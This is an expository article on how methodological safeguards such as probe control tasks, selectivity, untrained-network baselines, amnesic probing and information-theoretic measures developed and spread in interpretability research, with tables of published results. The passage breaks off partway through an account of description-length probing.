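# How methodological standards form and spread in interpretability research

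## Interpretability methods and what a methodological norm is

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what information neural networks hold and what computations they perform on it. Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but that procedure sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, without recording what they do. Researchers have to find that out by experiment. Several early results turned out to reflect the measuring tool or chance rather than the network, and critics proposed safeguards against both. Some of these safeguards spread, but others were hardly used outside the papers that proposed them.

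A methodological norm is a practice that researchers in a field expect of one another, so that leaving it out needs a reason. Researchers who run a drug trial without a comparison group, for example, have to justify that choice to reviewers. Interpretability has few norms this firm. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has developed without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. They open with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare.

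### The methods

A language model splits a text into words or pieces of words and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that early interpretability researchers often studied, each word or piece of a word has 768 activations at every layer.

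A researcher might ask whether such a layer encodes part of speech, such as whether "bark" is a verb, as in "the dogs bark", or a noun, as in "the bark peeled". None of the 768 numbers is labelled "verb", so the researcher needs a method to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the available approaches by their starting point. Some researchers start with a human concept, such as part of speech, and look for where the network represents it. Others start with the network, break it into components and try to work out what each one does.

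Probes belong to the concept-first approach. A researcher collects activations for many thousands of words that people have already labeled by part of speech, then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier is usually linear, so its score for "verb" is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a word's activation. The researcher then tests the classifier on words that were not in the training data.

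Steering also starts from a concept, but it changes the network's output. The researcher might subtract the average activation for nouns from the average for verbs to get a direction *v*. During a later run, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the network continues the text as if it had just read a verb.

Saliency maps score each pixel of an image, or each word of a sentence, by how much changing it would affect the model's output. A map for "the dogs bark" might mark "dogs" as the word that most affects what the model predicts next. The method became established in image classification, and it does not show what happens in the layers between input and output.

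In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on "the dogs bark", saves one activation, and inserts it at the matching place while the network processes "the bark peeled". The effect of the patched component is the resulting change in some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for a next word that fits after a verb. Repeating this for many components can identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Attention heads move information between word positions, so a circuit in this example might include the heads that bring information about "dogs" to the position of "bark".

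Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on a network's activations and need no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller model that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which nearly all the α's are zero for any given word. A researcher names a feature after reading the texts on which it is active. If a feature is active mostly on verbs, the researcher might call it a "verb feature", but that name is a guess that still needs testing.

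### Decoded, learned, used

Suppose a probe predicts part of speech from a layer of BERT with 92% accuracy. This shows that the layer contains enough information for a classifier to decode part of speech. It doesn't establish that BERT learned part of speech in training or that BERT uses it when predicting words, though people have often taken such results to mean both.

Decoding claims are the easiest to check. The researcher needs test words not used in training and the score that guessing would get. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT to distinguish twelve broad parts of speech. It scored 92.3%, while always guessing the most common tag would have scored 31.8%. A low score would have been less conclusive, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is there.

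The claim about learning needs a comparison with something that did not learn, or learned less. This matters for part of speech because most words have only one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that most of the information needed for tagging is in the word itself and that sentence context adds little. If a probe that saw only the identity of each word scored 90%, the probe trained on the layer would be only two points better. Researchers therefore train the same probe on simple word vectors that ignore context, or on a network with random weights. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. Control tasks, which give every word type a random tag, test how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*,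 directly measured what a layer adds beyond the word vectors. On that measure, part of speech stayed accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

For use, the researcher has to intervene. Elazar and colleagues did so by erasing part of speech from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions that it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and went on until no probe could beat the commonest-tag score by more than a point. Then they let BERT predict words from the damaged activations. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 62%. Any damage might do that, so they also removed an equal number of random directions, and accuracy fell only to 90%. (BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment. With the word hidden, accuracy went from 57% to 33%, and random removal cost two or three points.)

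The same experiment had a different result for another property, whether a word began a phrase. A probe could identify this 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but erasing the information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much erasing the property worsened BERT's predictions.

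*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods up to mid-2026, points out that unchanged performance after an intervention does not prove that the network didn't use the information, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route. The phrase-boundary result is good evidence against inferring from a probe that a model uses the information, but weaker evidence that BERT ignores phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggested that earlier layers might already have processed them.

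### Two communities

Two groups of researchers developed this work, and for several years they rarely read each other's papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history in *Mechanistic?*. The older group comes from natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural models. They founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics added an interpretability track to its main conference. Most of the early argument over probes, baselines and causation took place in venues like these.

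The other group began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research that traced circuits in image classifiers, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which were meeting growing scepticism. Some of the researchers moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models. Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, and joined because they worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 the group mostly shared its findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

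The two groups studied the same kind of model with much the same tools, but they read different papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Most of the work on controls for probes appeared between 2018 and 2021, so a newcomer who learned the field from such a tutorial could train a probe competently without knowing that it needed a control. An influential guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, an organiser of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that a new paper had left out about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that the forums were producing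 interpretability research.

This evidence is anecdotal. Saphra and Wiegreffe gathered posts by irritated NLP researchers and looked at a few tutorials, but did not count citations. They also assigned papers to a community by the lead authors' background and contacts, which leaves room for judgement. The explanation is still plausible, because researchers learn standards from the papers they read and the people who review their work, and until about 2023 the two groups shared few papers or reviewers.

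The distance has since shrunk. Naomi Saphra and Yanai Elazar co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic and EleutherAI, and the survey's list of standards for probing begins with control-task baselines.

### Known, cited, carried out, enforced

A field's acceptance of a safeguard can be divided into four degrees. A safeguard is *known* when researchers in the field can name it, as seen in surveys and courses. It is *cited* when papers refer to the work that proposed it. It is *carried out* when papers report using it and give the result. It is *enforced* when someone with power over the work, such as a reviewer or benchmark organizer, penalizes its omission. To be a norm, a safeguard must at least be carried out often enough that omitting it raises questions.

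The degrees need not occur in that order. A researcher can compare against a random network without citing anyone, and a paper can cite a critique in its introduction and then do what the critique warned against.

The history of amnesic probing shows that citation and practice are only loosely connected. Elazar and colleagues used an erasure technique, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), that was later found to damage more than its target, and by 2023 several less damaging replacements existed. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) searched Google Scholar for papers since 2024 that mentioned neither of two leading replacements. They found 125 citations of INLP and 59 of amnesic probing. Many of these may be passing references, so the count does not measure misuse, but some of the papers did use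 INLP even though replacements were available.

Medicine has studied this gap for longer. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System* takes a model of how doctors take up clinical guidelines and applies it to the treatment of nerve pain. The model's stages are awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence. Adoption means intending to follow a guideline, and adherence means following it in a way an observer can confirm. *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* reports that at a teaching hospital in Khartoum, 92% of doctors knew the guidelines for high blood pressure, 71% said they used them, and adherence was 38%. The agreement stage has no counterpart among the four degrees, but a researcher may know about a control and leave it out because he or she thinks it is mistaken.

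Some recommendations are also stronger than others. Belinkov advised researchers in 2021 to consider proper controls but did not argue that every study must run all of them. Five years later, Barez and colleagues set out six standards for probing studies, including simple probes, causal tests and repetition across random seeds. Such a list can make practices known, but authors and reviewers can still ignore it.

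### Reproduction and replication

A field can also catch a false result by reproducing or replicating the study. Reproduction means rerunning the study's own code on its own data to check the reported numbers. Replication means testing the study's claim again with new code, data or models. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did some of each for amnesic probing and got different results from the two.

They first repeated the INLP experiments on the original data splits, for the three properties whose data they could get. The probe accuracies were within a point of the originals, but the effects of erasure differed by more than that, at least for fine-grained part of speech, which has 45 tags and separates, for example, past-tense from present-tense verbs. They then repeated the experiment with two gentler techniques. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, which it finds by comparing the average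 activation for that tag with the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the tags. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) at predicting visible words, which is 94.1 before any erasure.

| Erasure | Coarse tags erased | Random directions, same number | Fine tags erased | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 61.9 | 89.7 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
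| INLP, rerun | 73.0 | 90.2 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

For coarse tags, the rerun gave different numbers, but erasing part of speech still hurt performance more than erasing random directions. For fine tags, the finding reversed. This seems to be because INLP's random starting values affect how many rounds it needs. The rerun removed 765 directions, while the original run had removed 585. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing for the network to use, and the comparison is no longer informative. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues borrow a scheme that separately assesses whether a study's numbers, findings and conclusions reproduce. Under this scheme, the coarse-tag result fails only on the numbers, while the fine-tag result also fails on the finding.

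Yet replication supported the claim that failed to reproduce. Erasing fine tags with LEACE lowers BERT's performance by 23 points, while random removal has almost no effect, so BERT does seem to rely on them. But the effect shrank from 82 points to 23 for fine tags and from 32 to 4 for coarse ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which rates four families of methods on scientific criteria, gives only probing a clear pass for reproducibility. That rating fits the probe accuracies here but would be too generous for the interventions built on probing. The replication was also limited to BERT, and the published figures come from a single run.

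## How control tasks test a probe

A probe is a trained model, so its score may partly reflect what it learned from the labels rather than what the network encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 blog post, the natural language processing researcher John Hewitt compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's images. Nobody would say that the camera had learned to recognise objects. The same mistake is possible with a language model's activations. If they preserve the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn anything from them that it could have learned from the sentence.

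Researchers knew of this worry by 2018 but disagreed about what to do. Some trained only linear probes because they were looking for information that was easy to read off. Others preferred multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or more hidden layers, because a language model might encode a property in a form that no weighted sum can detect. Belinkov quotes a 2018 warning from Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. Such warnings didn't give researchers a way to tell how much of a particular score came from the probe itself.

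### Untrained networks as a baseline

An early remedy was to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results. Such a network has learned nothing, so whatever the probe decodes from it must come from the input, the network's architecture or the probe itself.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, wrote ten tests of what a network's summary of a sentence contains, each with 100,000 training sentences. They trained three kinds of network on seven tasks, including translation, and compared them with untrained versions. A probe using the output of one untrained network could tell whether a sentence's main verb was in the past or present tense 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.5 to 90.5% for the same design trained to translate. In another test, half of the sentences had one noun or verb swapped for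 an unsuitable one, and the probe had to spot the altered sentences. It scored 73.3% on the untrained network and between 73.2% and 73.6% on six of the seven trained ones.

Only the layers above the word vectors had random weights in these networks. The word vectors themselves were already trained. Averaging them, without any network, gave 89.1% accuracy on tense, probably because most sentences keep to one tense and the vectors reflect it. But averaging gave only 54.2% on the swapped words, where guessing would give 50%. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself contributed something, though they could not explain what. Training did help on other tasks. In a network that translated into French, it raised accuracy on whether the verb's object was singular or plural from 81.9% to 89.1%.

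Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used a baseline with random word vectors as well as random layers. Their networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time, and their probes were MLPs that chose among 45 part-of-speech tags. They also varied how many labelled sentences the probe received. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) alongside that of a simple rule that gives every word its most frequent tag.

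| Labelled data for the probe | Most frequent tag | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labels, the untrained network was only about three points behind. With 1% of the labels, the gap grew to twenty points, and the untrained network did worse than the simple rule. On a harder task with 1,327 tags, which also describe how a word combines with its neighbours, the untrained network was eight points behind with all the labels.

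Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many labels memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check whether the activations held enough information for this, they trained probes to identify a word a few places away from the current one. Probes on untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained network. Untrained networks seem to preserve information about nearby words well, and a probe with enough labels can use it to predict tags. The trained networks preserved less of this information, but probes on them still predicted tags more accurately, which is evidence that the trained networks had learned some syntax.

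An untrained baseline shows what training added to the network, but it doesn't directly measure how much the probe can learn by itself. The gap between the trained and untrained networks also depends on how much data the researcher gives the probe, and a three-point gap could support a quite different conclusion from a twenty-point gap.

### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's contribution by giving it a task that the network could not have learned. Their procedure depends on the difference between a word type and a word token. "The dogs bark" and "the bark peeled" contain two tokens of the type "bark". For part-of-speech tagging, the steps are:

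1. For each word type *v* in the corpus, draw a tag *C*(*v*) at random from the 45 real tags. Tags that are common in the real data have a proportionally higher chance.
2. Relabel the corpus by giving every token *xᵢ* the tag *C*(*xᵢ*), whatever its context. If "bark" drew "preposition", it counts as a preposition in both sentences.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new tags, and measure its accuracy on sentences that it has not seen.
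4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy on the control task can memorize an arbitrary tag for each of thousands of words. It could have scored high on the real tags in much the same way, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. If control accuracy is low, the probe is bad at memorizing tags word by word, so a high score on the real tags must depend more on other information in the activations.

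Hewitt and Liang name two essential features of this design, randomness and structure. Randomness means each word type gets its tag independently of everything else. A network cannot have learned these tags in training, because they did not exist until the researcher drew them. Structure means the tag depends only on the word type, so a probe that has stored the tag for "bark" will get "bark" right in a new sentence. Structure also means "bark" is no longer ambiguous, a simplification that *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticises.

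A control task can measure memorisation only if its labels have structure. If a researcher shuffled the tags token by token, a large probe might memorise all of the training sentences but would still score no better than a small probe on new ones. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, includes a check of this kind. Its probes sorted activations into three classes with 69 to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 33.2% over thirteen models, almost exactly what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the real labels are related to the activations, but it does not show how much the probes could memorise.

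Hewitt and Liang relate their idea to a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who found that neural networks can fit completely random labels. In that experiment, each training example had its own random label. Hewitt and Liang instead draw one label per word type, so a probe that memorises the labels can apply them to the same words in the test data.

Even a perfect memoriser would not score 100% on a control task, because some test words never occur in the training sentences. Let *s* be the share of test tokens whose type did occur there, and *g* the probability of guessing a tag correctly. The ceiling on control accuracy is then

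*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

If *s* is 0.96 and *g* is 0.1, for example, the ceiling is 96.4%. The real task has no such ceiling, because a probe can often tag an unfamiliar word from information about its context or ending. A few points of selectivity may therefore come from unfamiliar words alone.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tried the procedure on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its letters, then passes the vectors through two LSTM layers that add information about context. They took the labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text annotated for grammar, with about 40,000 training sentences.

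On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. Selectivity, the real-task accuracy minus the random-tag accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP was 0.1 points better at the real task and 21.6 points better at memorising, so its advantage on the real task is poor evidence that the layer contains part-of-speech information that a linear probe misses.

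Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran the part-of-speech experiment with Hewitt and Liang's code and an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's bottom layer, whose vectors ignore context, the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags, so the highest possible accuracy should be at least about that. The original MLP scored 92.8% on the random tags, so it seems to have memorised nearly everything it could, though the comparison is rough because Voita and Titov used the test sentences and Hewitt and Liang the development sentences. On the first layer, the rerun gave results similar to the original, with 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones.

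Hewitt and Liang built another control task for dependency edge prediction, a syntax task in which the probe has to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "the dogs bark", "dogs" depends on "bark". The answer is a position in the sentence, and a random position such as "ninth word" would not exist in a five-word sentence. They therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. They used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, instead of the linear one.

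The table gives their results on ELMo's first layer. For the "tuned" probes, they used selectivity to pick the settings by hand.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
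| Linear / bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Linear / bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

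(Rounding explains differences of 0.1. Hewitt and Liang's running text has 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but that figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

On dependencies, the default MLP with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control task's arbitrary rules than on real syntax. But the MLPs were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe on real syntax, and the MLP with two hidden layers still led by almost two points after tuning. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that ELMo holds some syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract. A researcher looking for such information may have good reason to choose a less selective probe.

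Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe. It switches off a random part of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step, so that the probe cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout made the linear and bilinear probes more selective, but on part of speech it made both MLPs slightly less so. Researchers use dropout to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. But a probe can memorise thousands of words without overfitting in this sense, because a memorised tag is still correct when the same word appears in a new sentence.

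Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The one-hidden-layer MLP's part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Ten units are apparently enough to sort words by grammatical category, but they leave less room to memorize thousands of unrelated labels. Training on fewer sentences, as Zhang and Bowman had done, also made part-of-speech probes more selective, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was especially useful for dependencies, though Hewitt and Liang had to search for the right strength.

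Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the Treebank labels "rental" an adjective. But they often mistook singular names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLPs detected "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and then combined the two signals. They guessed this from reading examples and did not test it. If they are right, a flexible probe can produce a category that the network itself doesn't represent.

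### Comparing two layers

Researchers often use probes to find out which layer of a network best represents a property. Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represented part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity, and included an untrained LSTM layer that received the same word vectors as ELMo's own layers.

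| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | MLP: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer scores 0.6 points higher in accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher in selectivity. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, which may make it easier to train a probe to identify each word and assign its usual tag. That would explain the first layer's higher accuracy even if it doesn't represent part of speech any better. Hewitt writes in his blog post that the result "merely reopens the question". His later results from conditional probing are also consistent with this explanation.

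The untrained layer shows why the two kinds of control are complementary. The MLP's part-of-speech accuracy is 97.1% with the untrained layer and 97.0% with ELMo's second layer, so a researcher with only this baseline might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech. But the selectivities imply that the MLP scored about 95.5% on the random tags with the untrained layer and 88.2% with the second layer. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, yet the probe tags their parts of speech about equally well, so it probably relies on information that ELMo acquired in training. This inference is uncertain because a probe may need only part of a word's identity to guess its tag. For example, the ending *-ly* often indicates an adverb but would not be enough to recall a random label.

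### What others could copy

The procedure is easy to add for anyone who already trains probes. It requires no new text, annotation or activations, only one more small classifier, and it produces a single number that can be reported next to accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also released their code and data, which Voita and Titov could build on the following year. The paper's visibility also helped, as EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, named it a runner-up for best paper in 2019.

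They offered selectivity as a way to build intuition about probes and did not say how selective a probe has to be. The results would not support a general threshold anyway. The highest selectivity of any default probe on dependencies was 6.6, which would be close to the lowest on part of speech. The highest possible selectivity also depends on how much the training and test vocabularies overlap. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity only as high or low. There is also no rule for weighing selectivity against accuracy when the two favour different probes, as they do for dependencies.

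Researchers have to invent a new control for each task. Even moving from part-of-speech tags to dependencies required new random rules. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Sentences seldom repeat, so memorising a random label for each training sentence would rarely help a probe on the test set.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from an activation whether the model will succeed at a task. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers built two controls to address this. One gives all activations at the same position a single random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words, to measure what the probe decodes beyond position. The other shuffles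 the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate intact and tests whether the probe can separate successes from failures there. Selectivity on the second control was positive for all 50 main probes. Because the controls test different things, a selectivity figure from this study means little unless the reader knows which control it refers to.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its task needs no control of this kind. Its linear probes predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and test data, so memorised answers are useless. In the ceiling formula, *s* is zero, so every probe would score at the guessing rate on the control, and selectivity would add no information beyond ordinary accuracy. The argument is sound for memorised words, but it doesn't remove the older worry that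 a strong enough probe could learn to count letters itself from activations that merely preserve the spelling. The choice of a linear probe matters here for that reason. A control task based on word types would not have detected this problem either.

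## Objections to control tasks and the measures proposed instead

Researchers who responded to Hewitt and Liang in 2020 largely agreed that a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, but disagreed about what to compare it with. Some proposed other ways to separate what the probe learns from what the network encodes. Others objected that even a perfect separation would not show whether the network uses the information.

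### The sentence already holds the information

The most radical objection came from Pimentel and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a word's tag *T* and its activation *R*, this is

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

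*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the activation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the English data, *H*(*T*) is 3.61 bits, about the same as for a choice among twelve equally likely tags.

Nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) exactly, because that requires the true probabilities, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct tag. Apart from sampling error, it cannot be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), and a better probe comes closer. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however large, since choosing a weaker probe for its selectivity only makes the estimate worse.

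They then apply a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function *c*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two words in context ever get exactly the same activation, which is nearly certain, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, so they contain just as much information about the tags. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every network that preserves the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that researchers would learn about language from such a probe, but nothing about the network.

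The argument is sound, but it counts against mutual information as a definition at least as much as against control tasks. A sentence scrambled by a fixed, reversible code still holds all the information about its parts of speech, but nobody would call it a good representation of grammar. Researchers usually want to know how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and urged the field to define ease of extraction, but did not attempt to do so themselves.

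### Gain over a control function

They still wanted a baseline. Their control function *c* replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word type, and the gain is the information this loses:

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

In practice, the measure is the cross-entropy of a probe trained on the replacement vectors minus the cross-entropy of a probe trained on the activations. The tags stay as they are, so "bark" can still be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

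Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task removes ambiguity by giving each word a single tag. Because the tags are also random, they argue, the task is easy, does not resemble language, and can be solved optimally with a lookup table. This is true, but Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that only memorisation could solve. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning words is part of knowing a language. This objection is stronger, because part of speech depends mostly on the word, and a probe that memorises poorly may miss information that the activations hold.

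They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. One control used fastText, a set of pre-trained word vectors. The other used vectors that started random and that the probe learned from the tagged data. The table shows the remaining uncertainty about part of speech in bits, and the gains both in bits and as a percentage of *H*(*T*).

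| Language | *H*(*T*) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 (27.0%) |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.54 (17.1%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it beat fastText in all eleven, by 1.2 to 12.2%.

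In theory, a gain can never be negative. The negative values arise because real probes learn from limited data, which the definition ignores. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of control function. In Turkish, BERT shows a negative gain over fastText but a clearly positive one over the learned vectors.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that gain and selectivity are equivalent. They showed that a probe's cross-entropy can be low either because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction was valid after all. They also derived nearly identical error terms for the two measures when selectivity is expressed in cross-entropy too. But the derivation assumes that the random tags are independent of the activations. They are not independent in Hewitt and Liang's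 design, because each word has a fixed tag and the word can be recovered from the activations. This is how even a linear probe on ELMo could learn most of the random tags.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment is no more convincing. They report that the two measures "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe configurations, but the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish (1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation). They considered these correlations high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each measure correlated about as weakly with each other (0.06 to 0.18). A better conclusion is that the choice of measure, and even of its units, largely determines which probe looks best. Belinkov nevertheless cites the paper as showing that the two measures are almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically.

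### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Pimentel and colleagues had left ease of extraction undefined, and Voita and Titov proposed measuring it by description length. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, and Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits she must send for him to know every tag. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits because there are 45 possible tags, so the 950,028 training labels take about 5.2 million bits. With a probe that gives the correct tag probability *p*, a label takes only −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0.014 at *p* = 0.99. But Bob needs the same probe, so the description length also includes the bits needed to get it to him.

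In the online code, Alice sends the tags but not the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags, 950 of them, uncompressed, which takes about 5,200 bits. She and Bob then train identical probes on these tags, and she uses hers to encode the next 950. They retrain on all 1,900 and continue in growing blocks until the last one, which holds half the tags.

Slow learning therefore makes the code longer. Suppose that after 3.2% of the data, one probe needs 0.2 bits per tag for the next block of about 29,000 tags, while another needs 2 bits. The block takes 5,800 bits with the faster learner and 58,000 with the slower one. Even if both end up equally accurate, this block alone adds about 52,000 more bits to the slower probe's total, which is more than half of the whole code for ELMo's best layer.

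In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the tags. The length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E<sub>θ∼β</sub> Σ log₂ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

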